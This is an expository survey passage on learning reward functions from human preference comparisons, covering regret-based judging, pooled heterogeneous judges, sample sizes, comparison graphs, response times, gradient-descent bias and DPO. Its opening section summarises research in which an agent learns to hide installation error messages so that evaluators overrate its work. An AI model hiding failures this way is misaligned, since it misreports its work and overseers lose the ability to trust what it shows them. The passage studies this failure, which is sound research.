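People who evaluate an AI agent's work often see only a log or a final message and have to guess at the rest. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an evaluator who forms a belief about what the agent did and compares two pieces of work by their expected returns under that belief, with logistic noise. An ordinary reward model fitted to these comparisons converges to how good the behaviour looks to the evaluator.

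One of their examples is an agent that tries to install software and can hide any error messages. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5, and not trying 0. A success looks the same whether or not the agent was hiding errors. An evaluator who sees an empty log thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or never tried, and so values the log at −2.5.

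| What the agent does | True average return | Average return as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −2.5 |

The fitted reward favours hiding errors, and more comparisons only make the estimate of 1.75 more precise. This happens even though the evaluator isn't careless and suspects a hidden failure half the time. With these numbers, the fitted reward stops favouring hiding only when the evaluator, seeing an empty log, thinks a hidden failure is more than 80 per cent likely.

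Lang and colleagues call this failure *deceptive inflation*, where the policy looks better than the best policy does and the evaluator overrates it by more. The opposite failure is *overjustification*, where the policy gives up true return so that the evaluator will underrate it less. In their example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, and a sceptical evaluator assumes that the agent did nothing. The agent learns to print a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only possible failures if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. Under that condition, a policy that is best by the fitted reward but not by the true reward must show at least one of them when compared with a truly best policy that the fitted reward ranks lower.

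A developer who knew the evaluator's beliefs could build them into the model of choice. This would solve the problem of the long logs, because the comparisons would then determine every return up to a constant, but it wouldn't solve the problem of hidden errors. A success looks the same to the evaluator whether errors are hidden or shown, so the comparisons determine only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by the evaluator's belief. A reward function that gives an enormous value to success with errors hidden, and a correspondingly low value to success with errors shown, fits the comparisons as well as the true one.

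In four small simulations, the ordinary method never found the best policy, while a method that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because the comparisons left the returns ambiguous. They also prove that, without such ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the returns. The method is hard to use in practice because nobody knows what an evaluator believes about everything an agent might have done out of sight.

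### Judging by regret

Even an evaluator who sees everything may not judge a stretch of behaviour by its total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare a car speeding unharmed towards a brick wall with one that swerves and only scrapes the wall. The first car has lost no reward yet, so its total is higher, but most people would say the second did better.

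Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret*, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When no chance events are involved, the regret of a stretch from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$\text{regret}=V^*(s)-\big(\text{rewards earned}+V^*(s')\big)$$

where $V^*$ is the return that the best policy would earn from a given state onwards. For the robot that travels to Goal through Hill or Valley, $V^*$ at Start is 9. The single step to Hill earns 0 and leads to 10 one step later, worth 9 after discounting, so its regret is 0. The step to Valley earns 4 and leads to a further 4, for a total of 7.6 and a regret of 1.4. A judge who sums rewards prefers the step to Valley 98 per cent of the time, whereas a judge who goes by regret prefers the step to Hill 80 per cent of the time.

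If a developer assumes summed reward but the judge goes by regret, the fitted rewards for single steps equal the negated regrets, up to a constant. The step to Hill then appears 1.4 better than the step to Valley, and the last step of each route appears equally good. A robot trained on these rewards still correctly takes the Hill route. But if the road beyond Hill closes, the robot goes to Hill anyway, because the reward for reaching Hill still includes the old value of the road ahead.

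When chance plays a part, regret depends on the decision, not the luck. Buying a lottery ticket has the same regret whether it wins or loses. In theory, even error-free judgements therefore show which gambles are worth taking. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons by regret determine a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, with or without noise. Comparisons by summed reward don't guarantee this when judges never err, or when they compare stretches of equal length in a task that can end early. For example, if the true reward is a penalty of 1 for every step until the goal, the fitted reward could be a bonus of 1 per step, and the best policy would be never to reach the goal.

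Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by setting the rewards themselves, so that they knew what people were trying to achieve. They taught volunteers a game in which a van drives across a grid to make a delivery, with every reward expressed as a sum of money. After excluding people who had not understood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these with a loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means that the regret model typically gave the choice people made a probability of about 57 per cent, while the summed-reward model gave it 54 per cent. The regret model therefore describes people better, but it leaves most of the variation in their choices unexplained.

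With about 90 preferences or fewer, the regret model led to policies that drove near-optimally more often than the summed-reward model did. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. However, Knox and colleagues had collected part of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without that part it led to worse driving than a random policy. The regret model, for its part, assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is doubtful in tasks where they have little expertise. It also requires the computer to estimate the best possible return under each candidate reward function.

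### Many people, one function

So far all the judges have had the same utilities. Suppose instead that 60 per cent of people prefer A to B by 3 and the other 40 per cent prefer B by 10, and that each makes Bradley–Terry errors. The share of comparisons that A wins is

$$0.6\,\sigma(3)+0.4\,\sigma(-10)=0.572$$

The fitted margin is $\log(0.572/0.428)$, which is 0.29 in favour of A. But the average utility favours B by 2.2, since $0.6\times3-0.4\times10=-2.2$. If the minority preferred B by 100 instead of 10, the average would favour B by 38, but the fitted margin would hardly change, because someone who prefers B by 10 already picks it almost every time.

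Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) describe the general pattern in *The Sign Estimator*. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that the differences in features between compared answers follow a bell curve. Standard training then recovers a weighted average of people's utilities, in which each person counts in proportion to the average of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is their probability of picking a given answer. The people who care or know most therefore count least, because $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 for someone who picks at random to 0.045 for someone with a margin of 3 and 0.000045 for someone with a margin of 10.

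No method can correct this from one comparison per person without further assumptions. If everyone preferred A by 0.29, A would also win 57.2 per cent of the time, and the data would look the same. Aouad and colleagues therefore assume *symmetry*, meaning that a deviation of any given size from the average utility is as likely to be above it as below it. The majority then prefers the answer with the higher average utility. When two answers have equal averages, the deviations balance and each answer wins half the time, and raising one answer's average raises its share above half.

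The *sign estimator* uses this fact. Like the method of Chambers and colleagues, it looks for the ordering that contradicts the fewest judgements, and it ignores the size of the fitted margins. With two answers it always agrees with the Bradley–Terry fit, since both follow the majority, but with three the two can differ. Suppose everyone gives B a utility of 0 and C a utility of −3, while half of people give A 4.5 and the other half give it −3.5. The average utility of A is 0.5, so A should come first.

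| Pair | Share won by the first answer |
|---|---|
| A against B | 50.9 per cent |
| A against C | 68.8 per cent |
| B against C | 95.3 per cent |

The order A, B, C agrees with every majority, so the sign estimator returns it. The Bradley–Terry fit puts B above A by 0.38, because it depends on the sizes of the shares and B beats C by a much larger margin than A does. The sign estimator's advantage is fragile here, because A's majority over B is only 50.9 per cent, and it takes about 12,000 comparisons of the two for that share to be two standard errors above one half.

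Aouad and colleagues prove that the sign estimator's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. Minimising the number of contradictions is computationally hard, and ordinary gradient descent cannot do it, so they replace the count with a smooth curve that gradually sharpens into a step during training.

They tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each a language model prompted with a real person's answers to a long survey. They measured the angle between the estimated utility and the average utility, where 0 degrees is a perfect match and 90 degrees means no relation. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle was 63 degrees for standard training and 41 degrees for the sign estimator. The share of pairs on which the estimate disagreed with the average utility fell from about 13 to under 8 per cent. The simulated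 people didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method can tolerate some departure from it. It also did better than a method that sorts people into two, three or five groups and fits a separate utility to each. But 41 degrees is a large error, and people simulated by one language model may differ from each other less than real people do, or in different ways.

Symmetry fails badly in the example with the 60/40 split. Like standard training, the sign estimator ranks A higher because the majority prefers it, even though average utility favours the other option. The method is therefore least reliable when a minority has much more at stake than the majority, which is also when the choice between majority preference and average utility matters most.

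### Whether a group has a true utility

All of this assumes that the average utility is the right answer. The argument for this goes back to John Harsanyi, who proved in 1955 that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if each member's choices between gambles are consistent, the group's choices are too, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. Aouad and colleagues rely on this result. On this view, a group has a true utility, and the only difficulty is estimating it.

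Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the weights, though, and neither do comparisons, which measure each person's utility in units of that person's own noise. The 40 per cent who prefer B by 10 may care less than it seems and be five times as careful as everyone else. In the majority's units, they would then prefer B by only 2, and the average would favour A by 1. We can't tell which answer the average favours without knowing how to convert one person's units into another's, and we can't learn that from choices between A and B, however many we collect.

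The opposite view is that a group has no utility function, because no single function produced its judgements. For example, three reliable judges might rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, which is the three-way cycle again. No utility function fits the pooled data, even though each judge is consistent.

Dong and colleagues show that a better reward model can make such conflicts more visible. A model that can't distinguish certain answers has to give them the same utility, which hides any cycle among them. A model with a richer representation distinguishes more answers, which exposes more cycles that it can't fit. In experiments on people's ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. This loss measures how well one function can summarise the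 group's choices, not whether it treats the group fairly.

If "true utility" means the function that generated the judgements, the second view is correct, and a group whose members want different things has no true utility to recover. A developer can still choose a standard for the group, such as the average, and estimate that. The weights in that standard determine how much each person's preferences count, and standard training sets them by default in favour of the people who are least sure. To apply any other weights, the developer has to record who made each judgement and ask each person more than once. Most pipelines that pool comparisons don't do this.

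## Choosing which comparisons to collect, and how many

Asking each person more than once makes preference data more expensive, and the cost of human judgements is already a major obstacle. From here on, we assume that all judges share one utility function and err exactly as the Bradley–Terry model describes. The remaining problem is sparsity, so a developer must decide which comparisons to pay for and how many.

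### Telling two answers apart

Let $\Delta$ be the margin between two answers and $n$ the number of times judges compare them. The logistic function has a slope of 1/4 at zero, so for small margins the better answer wins a share of about $\frac12+\frac{\Delta}{4}$. The observed share varies around this value with a standard error of about $\frac{1}{2\sqrt n}$. For 95 per cent confidence, a developer declares a winner only if the observed share is at least 1.96 standard errors from one half. If the better answer is to pass that test 80 per cent of the time (80 per cent power), its true share must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. This gives

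$$\frac{\Delta}{4}=(1.96+0.84)\times\frac{1}{2\sqrt n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\approx\frac{31}{\Delta^2}$$

In the running example, A and B have a margin of 1, and telling them apart takes about 35 comparisons. This is slightly more than the formula gives, because the logistic function flattens out. At a margin of 0.1 it takes about 3,100 comparisons, and at 0.01 it takes more than 300,000.

Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026) prove in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* that, whatever procedure the developer uses, the expected number of judgements must grow with the inverse square of the gap in the worst case, even if the developer stops as soon as the results are clear.

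The pairs that are hardest to order are also the ones where a mistake loses the least utility. A developer who takes the majority winner after 35 comparisons will get a pair with a margin of 0.1 wrong about 38 per cent of the time, for an average loss of 0.04. The average loss is at most about 0.06 for any margin. Collecting 3,100 comparisons on one pair therefore makes sense only if small differences in utility matter a great deal.

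### Utilities built from features

No developer can collect even 35 comparisons for every pair of answers a language model might give. The usual remedy is to assume that utility is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, such as the numbers that a language model computes for an answer just before its final layer. Each comparison then helps estimate the weights, which apply to every answer.

Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, compare what $n$ judgements can achieve with and without a further assumption. In general, the mean squared error in the margins shrinks in proportion to

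$$\frac{d}{n}$$

This is a *minimax* rate, meaning that no method can guarantee a faster one for every possible set of weights. If only $k$ of the features affect utility, the rate improves to

$$\frac{k\log(d/k)}{n}$$

Not knowing which features matter adds the logarithmic factor. If 20 of 2,048 features matter, the numerator falls from 2,048 to 93, so reaching the same error takes about 1/22 as many comparisons. If 92 matter, it takes about 1/7 as many.

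Both rates assume that the features are fixed in advance, that utility is linear in them, that the link is known, and that the weights and features are bounded. Both also measure error only on the pairs in the data. The faster rate requires most weights to be exactly zero, and the method that attains it searches every possible set of $k$ features, which is impractical.

These rates describe how error changes with more data, but they don't give the number of comparisons to collect. In the Bradley–Terry case with margins of at most 1, Yao and colleagues prove an upper bound about 1,280 times the faster rate. For 92 relevant features and the 76,300 comparisons in one public dataset, this bound allows a mean squared error of 4.8. The squared error can't exceed 4 anyway, because no estimate within the assumed limits can be wrong by more than 2.

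A practical alternative to the search is to add a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights to the loss. This pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero and doesn't require the developer to know $k$. Yao and colleagues prove that the error of this method shrinks at almost the best rate if the relevant features aren't too strongly correlated. Without that condition, their bound on the error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as much data instead of twice as much.

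They tried the penalty on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. When they trained only the final layer, it raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by at least 3 per cent, and with 800 comparisons it kept about 4.5 per cent of the 2,048 features. When they trained the whole network, it raised accuracy by only 0.9 per cent at the best penalty strength, probably because a network that can change its features depends less on choosing among them. The penalty also shrinks the weights it keeps, so it tends to understate margins.

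### Which items the comparisons connect

A low error on the compared pairs doesn't guarantee a low error on the rest. In a *comparison graph*, each item is a point, and a line joins two points if judges compare those items. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) shows how the shape of this graph affects the error.

The worst case is a comparison graph in two disconnected pieces. Suppose judges compare A, B and C with one another, and E, F and G with one another, but never compare across groups. Each group then has its own unknown constant, as separate prompts do, so even unlimited comparisons within the groups can't show whether A is better than E. A neural network will still rank A against E, but only by extrapolation.

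Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparing a single pair across the groups is enough in principle, because unlimited comparisons of that pair would determine the utility difference between the groups. This depends on knowing the link function. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) points out that under weaker assumptions about noise, a connected comparison graph can leave an error that no amount of data removes.

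With limited data, one link isn't enough even if the model is right. Suppose a developer spends 10,000 comparisons on 100 items of nearly equal utility, spread evenly over the chosen pairs:

| Pairs compared | Margin to estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | Any two items | 0.20 |
| Every item against one fixed item | Any two of the others | 0.28 |
| Two groups of 50, all pairs within each, one link between | Two items in different groups | About 1.0 |
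| A chain, each item against the next | The two ends | 2.0 |
| Two groups of 50, no link | Two items in different groups | Unlimited |

The single link receives only about four of the 10,000 comparisons, and its error carries over to every margin between the groups. In the chain, the errors of 99 links add up. Shah and colleagues prove that the disadvantage of such layouts grows with the number of items, and their simulations show the same pattern.

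However, comparing each item with a small fixed number of others gives the same rate as comparing every pair, provided that the graph has no bottleneck. Choosing partners at random usually ensures this. The number of comparisons can then grow with the number of items instead of the number of pairs. For the 100,000 outcomes mentioned at the start, that could mean hundreds of thousands of comparisons instead of five billion.

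Pukdee and colleagues extend this idea to models with shared weights, including neural networks. They define *connectivity* as

$$\lambda=\inf_{f,g}\frac{\text{average of }(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\text{ over the compared pairs}}{\text{variance of }f-g\text{ over the test answers}}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are any two utility functions that the model can represent, and $\Delta_f$ is a margin according to $f$. Connectivity is low if two such functions can almost agree on the compared pairs but disagree about the answers the developer will use the estimate on. If the model gives each item its own number, a graph in two pieces has zero connectivity.

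Connectivity and margin together give a guarantee about accuracy, the share of test pairs that the estimate puts in the right order. A pair comes out in the right order whenever the error in its margin is smaller than the margin itself. So for any threshold $t$, the estimate can fail only on pairs with a margin below $t$ or an error above $t$. The share of pairs with an error above $t$ is at most the mean squared error divided by $t^2$, and low connectivity raises the limit on that error. The result, which holds with high probability, is

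$$\text{accuracy}\ \geq\ \sup_{t>0}\left[\Pr\big(|\Delta|\geq t\big)-\frac{D\,C_n}{t^2\,\lambda}\right]$$

where $\Delta$ is the true margin of a test pair, $D$ is a constant, and $C_n$ measures how flexible the model is and shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. For example, if 80 per cent of test pairs have a margin of at least 1 and the mean squared error is at most 0.1, accuracy is at least 70 per cent. The bound assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is right and that the fitted model can represent the true utility.

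Pukdee and colleagues then measured both quantities on four public datasets. They trained the final layer of a reward model on 10,000 comparisons from each and tested all four models on the same questions, taken from UltraFeedback:

| Training data | Average fitted margin | Connectivity (ten-thousandths) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 per cent |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 per cent |
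| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 per cent |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 per cent |

The first two datasets contain mostly comparisons about safety, whereas the test covers general instructions. Their low accuracy is consistent with their low connectivity, and SHP has higher accuracy despite its smaller margins. UltraFeedback has larger margins than SHP and higher accuracy, despite its lower connectivity.

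But four datasets are too few to establish the pattern, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because it was tested on its own kind of question. HH-RLHF beats PKU-SafeRLHF on both measures yet has slightly lower accuracy, although the gap is barely larger than its standard error. The margins also come from the fitted models and may differ from the true ones, and another reward model supplied the test labels. In synthetic tests with known utilities, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, and not always good when it was high.

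### Random pairs and informative pairs

The simplest policy is to draw pairs at random from the kind of answers the trained system will produce. This keeps the comparison graph well connected, and the judgements don't influence which pairs come next. But it is wasteful, because many random pairs have an obvious winner and rare answers hardly appear.

*Active* methods choose the pairs expected to be most informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one comparison gives about a margin is $p(1-p)$, the same quantity that sets each person's weight in pooled data. Near-ties are therefore the most informative pairs for estimating utilities, even though their order takes the most comparisons to determine.

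Choosing comparisons well can greatly reduce the number needed. There are 499,500 pairs among 1,000 items, but a judge who never erred could sort the items with fewer than 10,000 comparisons if each was chosen using the results of earlier ones. Active choice also helps with the failure described at the start, in which answer D, with a true utility of −2, won its only comparison and so received the highest estimate. If the developer asks for one comparison between D and A, D has a 98 per cent chance of losing. If it loses, its estimate drops to 1, halfway between those of C and A, and the policy goes back to choosing A.

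A pair may be uncertain because nobody has compared it or because people find it hard to judge. More comparisons help much more in the first case, but a rule that selects only near-ties will keep choosing pairs of the second kind. In experiments with video clips, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the clips for which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this worked less well than choosing clips at random.

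Choosing comparisons actively is even riskier when the noise model is wrong. As the earlier example showed, when preferences are cyclic, the top-ranked answer depends on how often judges compare each pair. An active method sets those frequencies, so its selection rule can determine which answer ranks highest.

### Best-of-n pairs

Many developers build pairs by sampling several answers, having a judge pick the best, and pairing it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a Bradley–Terry model learns from such data when the judge makes no errors. In the simplest version the rejected answer comes from a separate draw. If the judge picks from $m$ answers and no single answer is common, their formula reduces to

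$$\hat u(y)=(m-1)\log F(y)+\text{constant}$$

where $F(y)$ is the share of sampled answers that are worse than $y$. The order of the answers is right. An answer better than 90 per cent of the samples leads one better than 50 per cent by 0.59 when $m$ is 2 and by 8.8 when $m$ is 16, and larger margins are easier to learn.

However, the fitted margins don't depend on the true ones. Two answers with very different utilities receive almost the same estimate if few sampled answers fall between them. For safety, the samples should therefore include enough mediocre answers to separate the harmful from the acceptable. Pukdee and colleagues found that raising the share of low-scoring answers in safety data improved accuracy, while raising the share of high-scoring ones reduced it.

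In the versions developers use, the rejected answer comes from the same batch as the winner. An error-free judge then never prefers the worse answer in a pair, so the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit and the loss keeps falling as the margins grow. As $m$ increases, the estimates of a model with bounded utilities approach those of the simpler version.

A large $m$ also reduces connectivity, because the chosen answers are nearly all excellent and the data contain few comparisons between middling ones. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, choosing from 2 answers gave accuracy up to 10 points higher than choosing from 8, although larger batches did better when data were scarce. On UltraFeedback questions, with a reward model as the judge, 2,048 pairs with $m=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $m=2$.

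Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend large batches when judgements are scarce, but this advice depends on how one counts the judge's work. They say that finding the best of $m$ answers takes at most $\log_2 m$ comparisons, rounded up. That is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, but each match is a comparison, and there are $m-1$ matches. Finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons, so the 2,048 pairs would take 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 pairs they replace. The advice holds only where people can pick the best of many at a glance, as they perhaps can with images.

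### Rankings and ratings

A judge who has read several answers can rank them all instead of naming only the best. Alovisetti and colleagues show that full rankings help most with the answers that seldom win. To recover the whole ranking from winners alone, the number of judgements must grow in proportion to $1/P_{\min}$, where $P_{\min}$ is the winning probability of the least successful answer. Full rankings avoid this factor. If a judge names the best of A, B and C by the usual logistic choice rule, C wins 9 per cent of the time, so the factor is 11. Adding D raises it to 83. The order at the bottom may not matter, though, for a policy that only has to return the best answer.

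Longer rankings don't change the basic rates. Shah and colleagues prove that asking people to choose the best of a fixed number of items, instead of the better of two, changes the error only by a constant factor. They also cite advice from psychology to show people no more than seven options. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, but these aren't independent judgements, because misreading one answer affects three of them. A developer who treats them as independent will be overconfident.

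Numerical ratings, like the willingness-to-pay answers, contain information about the size of differences. Shah and colleagues find that ratings and comparisons have the same error rates up to a constant, so the choice between them depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is. Ratings can also be biased, since a rater may score every answer to an unpleasant question two points lower. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that fitting the differences between ratings of answers to the same prompt removes such shifts. But each difference contains the noise of two ratings, and for utilities linear in known features, neither fitting the ratings directly nor fitting their differences is always better.

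### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, and a website can record the time at no extra cost. The *drift-diffusion model* from psychology explains the link. Evidence accumulates with random fluctuations until it reaches one of two thresholds, and it drifts towards the better option at a speed proportional to the margin. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a version in which the choices alone follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. With the thresholds at 1 and −1,

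$$\Delta=\frac{2\,E[Y]}{E[T]}$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the first option wins and −1 if the second does, and $T$ is the decision time.

Times help most where choices are least informative. At margins of 50 and 100, the better answer wins practically every time, but the average decision takes half as long at 100. For a single pair, the formulas of Sawarni and colleagues imply these numbers of comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 in the margin:

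| True margin | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 509 | 433 |
| 3 | 2,210 | 663 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 1,010 |
| 10 | 2.2 million | 2,000 |

With choices alone, the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the margin. Adding response times makes this growth roughly linear, but they add almost nothing at small margins, where the order of the options is uncertain. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites evidence that response times can also improve predictions of new choices.

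Sawarni and colleagues assume that everyone has the same utilities, whereas *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) gives each labeller their own. Response times may show how strongly each person prefers an option, which one choice per person cannot. In the earlier example, the minority made almost the same choices whether they preferred B by 10 or by 100, but the model implies that they would decide ten times faster if they preferred it by 100.

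The main source of bias is time spent on anything other than deciding. If a decision at a margin of 10 takes 0.2 units of time and reading adds another 0.2 that the developer doesn't account for, the formula above gives a margin of 5. A long interruption, such as a phone call, makes the person appear nearly indifferent. Sawarni and colleagues design a loss that they say is much less sensitive to small errors in the assumed reading time. They also note that researchers often treat this delay as constant for images, whereas for language it may depend on the text. Two long answers can take minutes to read but only seconds to choose between, so response times are likely to be more useful for images than for the text that most reward models score.

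## Fitting the estimate by gradient descent

After collecting the comparisons, a developer looks for the utilities that explain them best. Gradient descent finds these reliably if judges have compared each pair many times. But most preference datasets for language models contain each pair only once, so the fitted utilities depend heavily on how long training runs and which network it starts from.

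### What one comparison changes

Let $\theta$ stand for all the adjustable numbers in the model, and let $d=\hat u(w)-\hat u(l)$ be the fitted margin between the winner and the loser of one comparison. The loss for that comparison is $-\log\sigma(d)$. The slope of $\sigma$ at $d$ is $\sigma(d)(1-\sigma(d))$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\big[-\log\sigma(d)\big]=-\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\big(\hat u(w)-\hat u(l)\big)$$

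The first factor, $1-\sigma(d)$, is the estimated probability of the result that didn't occur. It is 0.5 if the two answers had equal estimated utilities, 0.12 if the winner's was already higher by 2, and 0.88 if the winner's was lower by 2. It can't exceed 1, which limits the effect of a single absurd judgement. The second factor determines which numbers change and by how much. If increasing a number would raise both utilities equally, the two effects cancel out and the comparison doesn't change that number.

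If utility is a weighted sum of known features, $\hat u(y)=\theta\cdot\phi(y)$, the second factor is just the difference in features, $x=\phi(w)-\phi(l)$. The curvature of the loss in any direction $v$ is then

$$\sigma(d)\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)(v\cdot x)^2$$

This is never negative, so the loss is *convex*. It has no false minima where gradient descent could get stuck, and small enough steps lead to the best fit from any starting point, provided that a finite best fit exists. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* proves that for linear rewards, the error shrinks exponentially in the number of steps. The proof confines the weights to a bounded region, so it doesn't depend on whether a finite best fit exists.

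### Ten comparisons or one

Suppose A beats B in 7 of 10 comparisons. The slope of the average loss with respect to the margin $d$ is $\sigma(d)-0.7$, which is zero at $d=\ln(7/3)\approx 0.85$. This estimate is near the true margin of 1, but partly by luck, because the standard error with ten comparisons is about 0.7.

If judges compare A and B only once and A wins, the slope is $\sigma(d)-1$, which is never zero. Once the margin $d$ is large, each step increases it by an amount proportional to $e^{-d}$, so it grows roughly as the logarithm of training time. The table shows two runs that start with both utilities at zero and use a step size of 0.1.

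| Training steps | Fitted margin, A wins 7 of 10 | Fitted margin, A wins 1 of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.85 | 7.6 |

If the second run is stopped early, the stopping time determines the size of the estimated margin, and the judgement determines only its sign. Stopping after 13 steps would give 0.98, which is very close to the true margin, but it would also give 0.98 if the true margin were 0.1 or 10, and −0.98 if B had won. The same problem can occur with ten comparisons, because A wins all ten about 4 per cent of the time.

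A penalty on large margins also sets the scale in place of the data. Adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}d^2$ to the loss for a single comparison limits the fitted margin to 1.6 when $\lambda$ is 0.1 and to 3.4 when $\lambda$ is 0.01. This is equivalent to assuming in advance that margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt\lambda$. In the earlier example, answer D had a true utility of −2 but won its only comparison, against C. With the same judgements, the stronger penalty puts D at 1.6, below A's 2, while the weaker one puts D at 3.4, making it the top answer.

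### Which direction the weights take

With many features, whole datasets behave like the single comparison. A dataset is *linearly separable* if some set of weights scores the winner above the loser in every comparison. Datasets are usually separable when features outnumber comparisons. The small Llama model that Yao and colleagues used feeds 2,048 features into its final layer, so some set of weights almost certainly fits all 800 comparisons in their smallest test, including any that the judges got wrong.

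Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens to the weights in this case. After $t$ steps they are

$$\theta(t)=\hat\theta\log t+\rho(t),\qquad \hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\|\theta\|^2\ \text{ subject to }\ \theta\cdot x_i\geq 1\ \text{ for every comparison } i$$

where $\rho(t)$ grows much more slowly than $\log t$, if at all. The weights grow without limit, but their direction settles on $\hat\theta$, the *maximum-margin* direction. Among all weights of a given overall size, those in this direction make the smallest fitted margin in the data as large as possible. This happens because $1-\sigma(d)$ shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, so late in training only the comparisons with the smallest margins still have a noticeable effect.

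The direction settles very slowly. The loss falls as $1/t$, but the distance from the final direction typically shrinks only as $1/\log t$. A developer watching the loss would therefore think training had finished while the relative weights of the features were still changing. Soudry and colleagues point out that further training can improve predictions even when the loss on held-out data is rising, because that loss also penalises overconfidence.

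In this direction, features that vary more in the model's representation get more credit, whether or not judges care about them. Suppose there are two features, accuracy and length, and the true utility depends only on accuracy. The winner of the only comparison is 1 unit more accurate and 2 units longer. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the difference in features, so length gets twice the weight of accuracy. Length then accounts for four-fifths of the fitted margin, since it contributes $2\times2=4$ and accuracy contributes $1\times1=1$. If length were measured in units half as large, it would account for sixteen-seventeenths.

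A second comparison can correct this. If its winner is 1 unit more accurate and 2 units shorter, the maximum-margin direction gives length no weight. So a few comparisons can be enough if they separate the features, but adding more won't help if the better answer is always the longer one.

The learned weights also depend on the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues stress that their result is specific to gradient descent and that adaptive methods such as Adam, the usual choice for language models, have a different bias. In *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, Li, Tang and Zou (2026) describe a family of methods that each maximise the margin under a different measure of the weights' size. A method that uses only the sign of each gradient, which Adam sometimes resembles, would give accuracy and length equal weights after the first comparison, so length would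 account for two-thirds of the margin instead of four-fifths. Li and colleagues also show that training on small batches can produce a fundamentally different solution from training on all the data at once, although momentum, which averages recent gradients, brings the two solutions closer.

The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that some directions that fit the training data generalise well and others don't, and that large margins come with generalisation guarantees. But these guarantees apply only to new comparisons drawn the same way as the training data. If longer answers win in the training data for reasons unrelated to quality, they will win in the new comparisons too.

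### Direct preference optimisation

In DPO, the policy itself plays the part of the reward model. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) sets out how this works. The standard second stage of training maximises estimated utility minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The best policy for this objective is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat u(y)/\beta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat u(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\text{constant}$$

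Every policy therefore implies a set of utilities, and the constant cancels when judges compare two answers to the same prompt. DPO puts the implied utilities into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the policy by gradient descent:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right)$$

Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and $\beta$ is 1. If A wins 7 of 10 comparisons, DPO produces a policy that chooses A 70 per cent of the time. If A wins the only comparison, the implied margin grows without limit and B's probability falls towards zero. A larger $\beta$ slows this down but doesn't stop it, because the margin eventually outgrows any finite penalty. With a separate reward model, the developer can stop fitting while the margins are still modest, and the KL penalty then keeps B's probability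 away from zero.

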